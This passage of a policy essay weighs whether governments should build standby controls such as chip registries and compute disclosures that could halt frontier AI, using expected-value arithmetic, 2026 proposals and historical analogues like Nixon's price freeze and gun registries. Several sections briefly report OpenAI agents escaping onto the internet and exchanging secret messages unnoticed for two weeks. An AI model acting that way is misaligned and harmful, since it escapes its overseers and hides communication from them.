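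How a government halts development also matters. If it can see how companies use compute, it could stop training and let safety research continue, which would raise B as well as e.

The formula also treats q as fixed, although companies might take more risks if they trusted the control to work. If this raised q from 10 to 12 percent, the expected loss from failing to halt when a halt is warranted would be 0.12 × 0.5 × 100 = 6 with the control, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 without it. The control's benefit would fall from 4 to 3, and its net value from +1.1 to about +0.1.

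Leicht's argument that unprepared governments will intervene clumsily instead supports having the control. The formula counts only the mistakes a control adds, but a control might also make mistakes that would have happened anyway less harmful. If it doubled the chance of an unwarranted halt from 5 to 10 percent but halved the harm from 20 to 10, the expected harm from unwarranted halts would stay the same. That term would then drop out of the formula, and the control would be worth +2.

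### Making a halt more likely can be good or bad

Induced use is a halt that happens only because the means to impose it exist. Opponents of standby controls usually treat it as a cost. In the formula, induced use raises m when a halt is not warranted and e when one is. The whole benefit of 4 in the example comes from warranted halts that would not have happened without the control. If a supporter's promise that the controls will never cause a halt were true, the controls would be useless.

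Even in the favorable version of the example, many of the added halts are mistakes. The control raises the overall chance of a warranted halt by 4 percentage points (0.1 × 0.4) and that of a mistaken halt by 4.5 points (0.9 × 0.05). It is still worth having because the benefit of a warranted halt is five times the harm of a mistaken one. If m is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the chance of a warranted halt still rises by 4 points, but that of a mistaken halt rises by 13.5, which is too much for the control to be worth having.

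Now suppose that officials cannot tell the two situations apart, so the control raises the chance of a halt equally in both. For every 10 percentage points it adds, society gains 1 and loses 1.8, before counting other harms. With these numbers, a tool that simply made halts easier would do harm. To be worthwhile, the control has to raise the chance of a halt much more when a halt is warranted than when it is not. Knowing where the chips are does little for that, because it helps officials stop AI development but not decide whether they should. The ability Carlsmith describes, to judge how risky the next step is, would help much more.

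### Waiting to build the controls

Supporters apply option value to AI and conclude that governments should prepare now. The same theory can support waiting, because laws and agencies are also hard to undo. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes this tension for pollution. A government that is still learning about the damage may want to cut emissions now in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to delay spending on pollution-control equipment, because that money is wasted if the damage turns out to be small.

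Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a policy that costs an unrecoverable $2 billion and prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage. It passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the government can wait ten years and learn whether the damage per ton of pollution will be high or low, waiting is better by $87 million. A fairly small change in one assumption reverses this result. If the pollution decays half as fast, so that more of the harm is permanent, acting now is better by $162 million.

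Other work on pollution does not settle which irreversibility matters more. The economist Charles Sims writes that the economic one, from sunk costs and "political inflexibility", is often larger than the environmental one. Saphores and Carr find that the two have opposing effects when environmental uncertainty is small, but that a government should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough. In Pindyck's example, greater uncertainty about the cost of the damage makes waiting more attractive. The answer evidently depends on what is uncertain, and AI policy involves almost every kind of uncertainty.

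Government rules tend to last. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that regulators should consider the value of waiting much more often for this reason, and cites a Deloitte estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated. That figure is only rough evidence, since some rules stay the same because they work.

With the illustrative values, as with the factory, waiting is better even though building now has a positive expected value. Suppose that m is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and that governments will know which in a few years. A permanent control built today is worth +1.1 in the first case and −0.7 in the second, or +0.2 on average. If governments wait, they will build it only if m turns out to be 0.05, so waiting is worth +0.55 on average.

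But waiting could greatly reduce the plan's value, because the danger may arrive first or the chips may become harder to find. In this example, the delay would have to destroy about 64 percent of that value before building now became the better choice. If governments could remove the control as soon as they learned that m was high, before it had done any harm, they would lose only the 0.5 they spent building it. Building now would then be worth 0.3, and a 45 percent loss from delay would be enough to justify building now. The case for adopting a control early is therefore stronger when the control is easier to remove.

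This assumes that governments would learn something about m by waiting. They might not, because how officials would use a power to halt AI may become clear only once they have it. Charlier's point would then be a reason not to delay, since governments that waited would know no more than they do today. A small trial could help. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends pilots to businesses because they allow learning without a commitment to full deployment. A government could start by registering only the few largest data centers. It would learn who asks for the data and what they do with it, which is useful evidence about repurposing. It would learn much less about how a president would use a power to halt AI in an emergency.

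### Disagreement about whether a halt is warranted

People who agree on every other number can still disagree about the control because they disagree about q:

| Chance that a halt is warranted (q) | Net value if m = 0.05 | Net value if m = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.2 | −4.1 |
| 10% | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| 30% | +9.3 | +7.9 |
| 90% | +33.9 | +33.7 |

When q is 30 percent or higher, the control is clearly worth having for either value of m. When q is 2 percent, it is not worth having for either value, and would lose 1.2 even if m were zero. The dispute about mistaken halts affects whether the control is worth having only for people whose q is between about 7 and 12 percent.

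This weakens the idea that readiness should appeal to everyone who puts the risk above zero. For the control with the lower m to break even, someone with a q of 2 percent would need to think a warranted halt saves about 373 units instead of 100, or nearly 19 times the loss from a mistaken halt. Many people would accept that ratio if the alternative were human extinction, but others would not, particularly if they thought a halt would only delay extinction.

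The risk of catastrophe is also different from q. Someone might think AI is quite likely to end in disaster but have a low q because they expect a halt to hand the lead to a less careful country. A person who thinks disaster is unlikely might have a higher q, because they expect clear warning signs if it approaches and think a halt would then work. Survey data on how dangerous people think AI is will therefore not show which of them should support a standby control.

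Research on forests suggests that option value may not decide whether standby controls are worthwhile. The OECD describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica. But option value mattered considerably less than ordinary factors such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. For AI, the equivalent factors are how likely a halt is to be needed and how much good it would do.

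## The case that the controls lead toward a pause

Some of the people who most want a halt to AI development and some of those who most fear one both expect it to become much more likely once governments have the means to impose it.

### Supporters who want the next step

MIRI openly describes how an off switch could lead to a halt. In April 2026, its *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* called a global halt the only sufficient response to the current situation, and advised starting with an off switch if a halt was not yet politically feasible. MIRI thinks that once the switch exists, an AI disaster could persuade people to support a short pause as a first step. Governments might also decide not to wait for a disaster, since a catastrophe could come without warning. This is consistent with MIRI's view that the off switch itself should be uncontroversial, but a legislator who opposes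 a halt and votes for the switch would be supporting a system that its designers hope will be used.

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on creating superintelligence, says in *Building the Pause Button* that it disagrees with people who think it is too early to press the button. Its steps for governments include introducing new chip firmware that would require owners to get a license for heavy use, and setting up an authority to issue the licenses. Governments would also list every company and data center that has AI chips now, partly so that officials could call these owners and later get them to install the firmware.

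PauseAI also thinks that the button already exists in some ways, because ASML's most advanced lithography machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case Taiwan is invaded. If so, the fact that governments have not used the switches to slow AI is slight evidence against the prediction. But the switches could only stop factories from making new chips and would not affect those already in data centers.

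Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe the pause button in more detail. Their version combines limits built into the hardware, a system for tracing chips from the factory to the user, and laws on exports and production. They compare these to the legs of a tripod, which is likely to collapse if one is missing. A chip registry is part of the tracing system, so on their account it could not support a pause until governments added the other two parts. They mainly want to show what a pause would require, and do not assume that the political will for this exists. An opponent could reasonably take the comparison as a warning that building one part will soon lead to calls for the others.

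### Compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan used in modeling a halt, would begin with a different control, compute allocation disclosures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 10, 2026) proposes them as a "first step toward pacing", and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 18, 2026) explains how they would work.

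A company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. AI would do some of the sorting and people would do the rest. The company would publish the share of compute that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for systems that watch for misuse. Another 7 percent is idle.

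Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because the same work can advance both. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that they can't define the category precisely. They would also have customer traffic reported separately if a company later uses it for training.

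According to Lifland, auditors must verify that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. They need a reliable count of the company's chips to do this, so the disclosures depend on something similar to a registry. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI needs these checks, except plans that simply shut off the chips. For instance, if a rule required approval for training runs, a company could evade it by training on chips that no auditor had seen.

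The second half of Larsen and Dean's proposal would impose the restriction by moving compute away from capabilities research, since disclosures alone restrict nothing. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example would have to cut its capabilities research by more than three quarters, and could use the freed chips for customers or safety work. The company with 100,000 H100s could use only 15,000 of them for capabilities research, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 77 days instead of 12, even if the company stopped all its other experiments.

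Lifland would slow research as well as training runs, because a company's researchers can keep improving their algorithms while it waits for approval to train. China could steal the unused methods during the wait, and progress might jump when approval comes.

Larsen and Dean expect disclosures to lead to limits in two ways. Companies could prove to competitors that they were slowing down, so they might start a "race to the top" as evidence of danger grew. And if a government later required pacing, it could write the rules faster because companies would already have built and tested the auditing system. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want the year to be used to establish a more durable policy, and one of the two plans they suggest is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.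 Larsen and Dean have therefore publicly described a path from audited reports to an end to frontier training, and they hope governments will follow it.

But disclosures could also speed up AI development. A company that spends half its compute on capabilities research might raise that share if it learned that a rival was spending 64 percent. Disclosures would contribute little to a complete stop, because a government could order the chips turned off without knowing how companies divided their compute.

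In August, the same group had proposed a sequence that begins with the halt and uses finer controls to end it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The simplest option it describes is a temporary pause, imposed by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could then resume research under minimum allocations, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. The group's ideal would take more preparation. Independent assessors would judge each company's risk, which would be capped at perhaps 1 percent existential risk a month. If the danger seemed far enough away, the group would consider skipping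 the pause.

### Opponents who fear the machinery

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would probably do harm. She doubted that governments could ever agree on a global pause that worked, and thought that if they could, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. Most of her case was about other harms: safety researchers would have to study weaker models, improving hardware would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended, and research would move to countries with looser rules.

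She made her argument when GPT-4 was the leading model, and she thought researchers could already align it fairly well. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 makes her optimism harder to share, but her argument about tyranny does not depend on that optimism. In her account, governments decide on a pause and then build the machinery to enforce it, while standby controls would put the machinery in place first. Someone who accepts her argument therefore has a reason to worry about the controls even if no pause ever follows. That reason is much weaker for a national list of chip owners than for a global enforcement body.

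In the same year, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed its spread by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might do this by passing an explicit ban or by extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Regulators might also keep tightening the rules until they amounted to a ban. Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where new plants remained legal but capacity had hardly grown since 1990.

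Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody can prove that an AI system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. Waiting would also make restarting more frightening, since companies would have better hardware and could advance very quickly. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive over time, because the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if governments raised the cost of producing chips by 1,000 percent, a decade of progress might cancel the increase. Barnett thought a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He admitted he was unsure of this, and would have preferred even a police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent.

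A standby control would matter most if Barnett's gradual tightening occurred. An agency that already inspects data centers could add conditions one at a time, if its statute allowed it, and might never have to ask a legislature for a halt. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy and signed the July letter has a similar fear. He wanted preparation for pacing but promised to resist a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Mowshowitz, in his post on the letter, complains that other critics cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork for cooperation. Some critics probably do, but viemccoy's support for the letter shows that a person can take the danger seriously and still support preparation.

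### How one measure can lead to another

Both camps are making a slippery-slope argument. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, examines how one decision can make a later one more likely, even when many supporters of the first oppose the second. His best-known example is whether gun registration leads to confiscation. He identifies several mechanisms, at least five of which could lead from a chip registry to a halt.

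The simplest argument that the controls lead toward a pause is that they make one cheaper. A government that wants to halt AI development has to find the chips, and building a registry would cover much of the cost of that search in advance. This changes the decision only if the cost of the search was the obstacle. Suppose a halt costs 50 units in lost growth and 10 in finding and checking chips, and a registry saves 8 of those 10. The registry changes the votes only of legislators who think a halt is worth between 52 and 60 units. If few legislators are in that range, the registry has almost no effect, but in a closely divided legislature it could decide the outcome.

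Standby controls may make little difference to a halt in the United States alone, because the largest sites are already easy to find and Lifland and colleagues think the government could act without much preparation. Under an agreement with China, however, each country would worry that the other was cheating. The difficulty of checking may be the main obstacle to such an agreement, so a shared registry could make a joint halt considerably more likely.

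A law can also change attitudes, because people often assume that the reasons behind a law are probably sound. If a government registers chips because AI might escape human control, voters may conclude that the danger is real and accept stronger measures against it. Volokh points out in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that this effect depends on how people perceive the reasons for the law. Voters who heard that a registry was meant to stop smuggling would learn that chips are valuable to America's rivals, which is an argument for racing at least as much as for stopping. A registry might also reassure people that the government has AI under control, so fewer would demand a halt.

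Pressure to enforce the law is a third mechanism. Once a rule exists, people notice violations and may prefer a stricter rule to a useless one. Chip smuggling in spite of export controls, for example, has already prompted the proposal for location verification. Gaps in a registry could similarly lead to inspections, and then to consolidation. The pressure will continue only if the gaps are visible and legislators want to close them rather than repeal the law. Even then, the result is a more complete registry, which would still allow unlimited training. Enforcement would lead toward a halt only if governments had already limited training and companies were breaking the limit. A 15 percent cap would therefore create much more pressure toward a halt than a registry would.

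Volokh also considers shifts in political power. A registry would create jobs for officials and auditors, and sales for companies that make tracking hardware. All of them would have a reason to lobby for more controls, but they would push for a halt only if they gained from one. Auditors paid to check how companies use compute would lose business if those companies shut down, so they seem more likely to ask for stricter audits.

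Finally, a victory can create momentum, because politicians and donors judge a movement's strength partly by what it has recently won. Passing a registry could bring new allies to people who want a pause and discourage their opponents, but only if observers credit the pause movement with the victory. If legislators passed the registry mainly because they feared China, the movement would look no stronger. Momentum can also build without a new law. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became substantially more optimistic about the choices society would make, largely because of the July letter.

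None of these mechanisms depends on AI becoming more dangerous, so they could raise m, the added chance of an unwarranted halt, as easily as the chance of a warranted one. The way a government presents a registry might weaken the effects on attitudes and momentum, but it would not change the effect on cost, because officials can look up the same addresses whatever reason the legislature gave for collecting them.

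### What advocates' intentions prove

Opponents often quote pause advocates as proof of where the controls lead, but Volokh's examples show that such statements can be poor forecasts. Volokh quotes Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who favored a total gun ban. Krauthammer called the US assault weapons ban a "purely symbolic" move toward disarming citizens and hoped it would prepare the public for confiscation. Congress let the ban expire in 2004, and confiscation did not follow. Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments* also describes a Princeton health official who said in 1993 that there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission, then concerned with minors' access to cigarette machines, later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns.

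Campaigners' and opponents' agreement that the controls lead toward a pause is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups have reason to exaggerate. Campaigners have to persuade their supporters that a small step will lead to larger ones, and opponents have to persuade theirs that a small step is dangerous. Both groups may also be relying on the same few plans.

People with other aims support similar tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would also move compute away from automated AI research, but only if the research passed a threshold for severe risk. It would use part of the freed compute to spread the use of AI. The sponsors of location checks want to stop smuggling. A sponsor's intentions can't determine what a control does, because people who want a halt, a conditional slowdown or a more secure American lead could all support the same registry.

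Intentions are better evidence about who will campaign for the next step and how they might draft the first. A drafter who wants a halt has reason to include a rule that shuts chips down when monitoring fails. An opponent would learn more by checking the bill for such a rule than by looking at a list of its supporters.

The reaction of the most committed advocates to the July letter is also evidence that it was not a disguised call for a pause. Soares called it "softpedaling" and criticized it clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reprints. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it this way. He did not believe that security measures or oversight could contain machines that improve themselves. In his version,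 society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Soares was still glad the letter existed and thanked its coordinators.

Mowshowitz agrees with Soares's wording but thinks the letter would have lost many signatures if it had said "stop", which suggests that the signatories saw a difference between pacing and stopping. That difference mattered less to some of them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", and he wanted both options to be available.

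### The movement toward a slowdown in 2026

Calls to slow AI multiplied during 2026, although few compute controls existed. Some came even before proposals for standby controls became prominent. In March, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. His proposal did not depend on a chip registry.

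On September 3, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

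The one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, does not mention a chip registry or consolidation. Under the bill, the pause would begin before the new agency was running, and the agency would then monitor frontier systems. Belrose's account also puts the pause before the controls.

The bill's sponsors argued mainly from recent incidents. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The sponsors also quoted earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay development if their safeguards were inadequate, and presented the bill as enforcing those promises. This is the closest thing in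 2026 to the slippery slope that opponents fear, because the promises restricted nothing when the companies made them, and politicians later used them to justify a compulsory pause. But the promises were not compute controls, and Sanders had already proposed a moratorium in March.

The incidents also changed the minds of people closer to the industry. Mowshowitz wrote that before the attack on Hugging Face he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, but that afterward OpenAI in particular seemed to need a halt to fix severe problems. In August, Mowshowitz reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many others had become far more alarmed as they learned about the agents' message board. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for changing his view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies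 must slow the growth of AI's capabilities, partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

A politician could propose a slowdown without first having to persuade most voters that there was a problem. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too quickly. One poll cannot show whether opinion had shifted during the year, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a pause.

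The letter itself had one visible effect on proposals for limits. Lifland and colleagues published their plan for domestic pacing eight days after it appeared and presented the plan as a response. A request for tools had quickly produced a plan whose simplest option was a pause. But the group already wanted to slow AI and had recently published a plan for doing so internationally, so the letter probably affected the timing of the domestic plan more than the group's aims.

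On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei presented the announcement as the second part of his September essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

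Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the announcement but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would probably not be enough. Amodei had moved toward pacing but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so support for pacing does not automatically become support for a pause.

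No government control forced Anthropic to wait, and its rivals had no audited disclosures to check that it was waiting. If companies adopt such disclosures, they will provide a better test of Larsen and Dean's prediction. Voluntary disclosures would be weak evidence, because companies that already plan to slow down are the most likely to volunteer. There would be stronger evidence if a law required disclosures from every company and the share of compute going to capabilities research then fell, particularly during months without a serious incident.

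## What became of earlier standby powers and registries

Governments have held other powers in reserve, or registered property and people while promising to go no further. The outcomes differed widely across five American and Canadian cases.

### The price controls Nixon did not want

In August 1970, a Democratic Congress gave President Richard Nixon, a Republican, the power to control prices, rents, wages and salaries. According to Financial History (2021), Congress did this partly to embarrass a president who believed in free markets. The Economic Stabilization Act, part of *Public Law 91-379* (U.S. Congress, 1970), is about a page long and has the margin note "Standby controls". It let the president issue whatever orders "he may deem appropriate". He did not need an emergency or a further vote by Congress to begin the controls.

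Nixon signed the law only because the same bill extended the Defense Production Act, which he needed. In his *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act* (Nixon, 1970), he noted that he had already said he did not intend to use the new power. He agreed with economists from the previous administration that such controls suited only an extreme emergency, such as all-out war. He argued that if Congress wanted controls, it should make them mandatory. The House had just voted 270 to 11 against mandating a freeze itself, though it was willing to let the president order one.

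The power was due to expire on February 28, 1971. Congress extended it three times in the next few months, and Treasury Secretary John Connally told legislators that Nixon was still not interested in controls but would accept a renewal. The last extension, *Public Law 92-15* (1971), ran until April 1972 and barred the president from controlling a single industry unless prices or wages there were rising much faster than in the rest of the economy. This limit did not apply to a freeze on the whole economy.

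By then Nixon had used the power once. In March 1971, after builders and unions failed to restrain wages voluntarily, he set up a committee to approve construction pay agreements. First-year raises fell from about 19 percent in 1970 to about 11 percent in the next two quarters, according to *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act* in the Economic Report of the President (1972).

In mid-1971, Nixon still opposed general controls. At the end of June he told his advisers, "We will not have a wage-price board", according to PBS. In late July he called wage and price controls a scheme to socialize America (Abrams and Butkiewicz, 2016, *The political economy of wage and price controls*). On August 15, a year after the Economic Stabilization Act became law, he froze nearly all prices, wages and rents for 90 days.

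Inflation was only part of the reason for the freeze. Nixon was about to stop exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, which would effectively end the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, and he feared that the public would see this as a defeat. Abrams and Butkiewicz conclude from his secret White House recordings that he wanted the freeze to dominate the headlines and help him win the 1972 election. He understood the economic damage it would do. In a later study, *The Anatomy of a Policy Failure* (Abrams and Butkiewicz, 2025), they add that he never expected controls to end inflation, but changed his opinion of them because they were popular. In a poll of 1,114 people for Time magazine soon after the announcement, 73 percent thought the freeze was a good idea and 16 percent did not.

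The government had made almost no practical preparations for the freeze because officials feared that planning would alert the public. Most of the people who had to run it learned of it when everyone else did. Nixon gave the job to the Office of Emergency Preparedness, a disaster-relief agency with 300 employees, and about 2,500 tax officials helped part time. This was enough because most people obeyed. Tax officials made more than 85,000 spot checks and found over 90 percent compliance, and the government took only eight cases to court.

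According to the official account, Nixon went straight to a freeze partly because his administration expected the public to see voluntary guidelines as the first step toward compulsory controls. It thought that companies and unions would then raise prices and wages while they still could, and that the government would have to tighten the rules repeatedly. If AI companies rushed to finish training before a halt, a government would have the same reason to act without warning.

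Other controls followed the 90-day freeze, including a second freeze on retail prices in 1973, and the program lasted until April 1974. Nixon had not wanted the power, but by the end he had asked Congress to let him keep mandatory controls on medical care and construction, according to his *Statement About the Termination of the Economic Stabilization Program* (Nixon, 1974).

Without the 1970 act, Nixon would have had to ask Congress for the power to impose a freeze. Businesses could have raised prices during the debate, and he probably could not have announced the freeze on the same evening as the decision about gold. The act made this particular freeze possible, but it is harder to know whether there would have been some kind of controls without it. Congress had offered Nixon the power once and might well have done so again. By the summer of 1971, a group of Republicans in Congress was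 planning a wage-price board, and Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted the administration to do more.

### Gasoline rationing, prepared but never used

Plans to ration gasoline were much more elaborate. During the oil crisis that began in 1973, the US government printed 4.8 billion ration coupons, according to Downsizing Government's *Department of Energy Timeline*. *Time* reported that the coupons would be about a third the size of a dollar bill, and that drivers would have to sign each one and write their license-plate number on it. According to an estimate in the Ford Library, rationing would take four to six months to begin, cost $2 billion and need up to 25,000 full-time staff, plus 3,000 state and local boards to handle exceptions.

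A 1975 law required the president to prepare a standby gasoline rationing plan. When the Senate approved one in May 1979, President Jimmy Carter argued for its option value in his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan* (Carter, 1979). "We do not expect that we will ever need to use this plan," he said, but he thought failing to prepare would be as foolhardy as having no army. Without a plan, he said, the government would need six to eight months to develop, pass and implement one during a crisis. The House rejected the plan the next day by 246 votes to 159.

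That summer, according to The Michigan Daily's *Rationing bill collapses in House*, the House voted to give Congress two chances to reject any plan, once when the president drafted it and again when he tried to use it. Under the final law, U.S. Congress' *Emergency Energy Conservation Act of 1979* (1979), Congress could block a plan only by passing a law, but either the House or the Senate could normally stop the president from activating it. To activate it, the president also had to find that fuel supplies had fallen, or were likely to fall, at least 20 percent short of demand for more than 30 days, and that milder measures would not be enough.

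Carter submitted a new plan in June 1980. It survived a House committee vote by 22 to 20, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980). On July 30, opponents tried to bring a resolution against it to the floor but lost the vote 209 to 205, as Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 1071* records. The country now had a legal rationing plan.

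In 1980, the U.S. Department of Energy still did not have a working standby system for rationing motor fuel. In its *Progress Report to Congress on the Standby Motor Fuel Rationing Plans* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1980), the department estimated that preparing one would take at least 12 months and cost $103 million, and that keeping it ready would cost another $25 million to $39 million a year. Once a president decided to activate it, rationing would take 90 days and about $464 million to start, and $474 million a quarter to run. In the first quarter, as many as 10 million motorists might get rations they were not entitled to, and 15 million might not get rations they were owed. The department thought that only a severe shortage could justify using the plan, and only if nobody found a better alternative.

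No president ever activated the plan, and the fuel shortage it required never came. In January 1981, Ronald Reagan ended federal price controls on oil and gasoline, which made a shortage less likely. The department's report had already pointed out that coupons would be worthless if prices could rise until people bought only as much gasoline as was available. The coupons printed in 1974 ended up at an Army depot in Pueblo, Colorado. According to Reason's *Viewpoint*, the paper was decaying and several million coupons were missing.

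Reagan also opposed having such powers in reserve. He vetoed a bill that would have let the president allocate oil supplies and control prices during a shortage. In his veto message, published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said he did not have, want or need such a power. He argued that even the threat of controls would discourage companies from building up their own stocks, because they would expect the government either to take those stocks or to provide cheap fuel. The Senate voted 58 to 36 to override the veto, five votes short of the two-thirds needed, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 560*.

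Reagan gave no figures for the effect on private stocks, but the danger he described can arise even if no one uses the power. The same is true of the risk that AI companies will be less careful if they trust a government to stop them.

The rationing plan is limited evidence that unused powers stay unused, because neither Carter nor Reagan faced a shortage that met the legal test. A president facing a 25 percent shortfall might have used the plan, and its supporters would then have said that it had worked as intended.

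### Forty-six years of draft registration

The United States has kept draft registration through several wars without returning to conscription. Congress let the president's authority to draft men expire in 1973, and registration stopped in 1975. Carter resumed it in July 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and said he hoped the country would not need a draft. Reagan had opposed registration during his campaign but kept it as president, after advisers told him it could save about six weeks in an emergency.

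No draft has followed, although the United States has since fought large wars in the Persian Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq. In October 2004, when the war in Iraq was straining the army, the House voted 402 to 2 against a bill to bring back conscription. Republican leaders had called the vote largely to end rumors of a planned draft. The army instead kept some soldiers beyond the end of their contracts. This is better evidence than the rationing case, because the government needed more soldiers and already had a list of young men, but still did not draft them.

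Registration does not let the president draft anyone. Congress would have to pass another law, and its members would have to defend that vote to the families of the men they sent to war. The all-volunteer force also gave the government an alternative that its military leaders generally preferred. A chip registry without the power to suspend training would resemble draft registration, since officials could know where the chips were but would have no authority to stop training on them.

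Congress has strengthened the register, however. For decades, men had to sign up themselves, and many did not. A defense law signed in December 2025 requires the Selective Service System, which keeps the register, to enroll eligible men automatically from federal records. The change is due to take effect on December 18, 2026. It fits the enforcement mechanism Volokh describes, in which gaps in a rule lead to a stricter rule. But Congress has not restored the power to draft, so pressure to complete a register need not lead to pressure to use it.

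### Two gun registries

New York City began requiring owners of rifles and shotguns to register them in 1967. Supporters presented this as a way to control dangerous weapons rather than prohibit them. In 1991, after mass shootings elsewhere had turned many people against military-style weapons, the city banned many semiautomatic rifles and shotguns. The police wrote to about 2,340 people who had registered such guns. Owners had to surrender them, disable them or take them out of the city, and then state under oath which they had done.

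The registry helped the city enforce the ban against owners who had obeyed the earlier law. Gun owners had warned of this in 1967, and it happened 24 years later. A chip registry would create a similar risk for companies that report honestly, but it would not list smugglers.

But there is little evidence that the registry caused the ban. California had no rifle registry when it banned many of the same kinds of guns in 1989, and it then made existing owners register them. Legislators in New York had the same shootings to react to. The registry probably mattered mainly after the vote, when the police used it to find out where to send their letters.

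Canada passed a law in 1995 that required owners to register all rifles and shotguns. The government had estimated that the program would cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees. In 2002, the auditor general expected the cost of the whole firearms program to exceed C$1 billion by 2005. Many rural owners and several provincial governments fought the registry, and the Conservative Party promised to abolish it. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011, and in April 2012 they abolished the registry and ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec sued to keep the records for its own residents, lost in 2015, and later built its own registry.

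Destroying the list did not prevent a ban. In May 2020, less than two weeks after a mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada's Liberal government banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. Many of these guns had not needed registration since 2012, so officials had no complete list of owners. The two registries and the bans in California and Canada suggest that public alarm can lead to a ban with or without a register, and that a register makes the ban easier to enforce. In the formula for the net value of a standby control, a register would therefore raise e, the chance of achieving a warranted halt, without necessarily raising m, the added chance of an unwarranted one.

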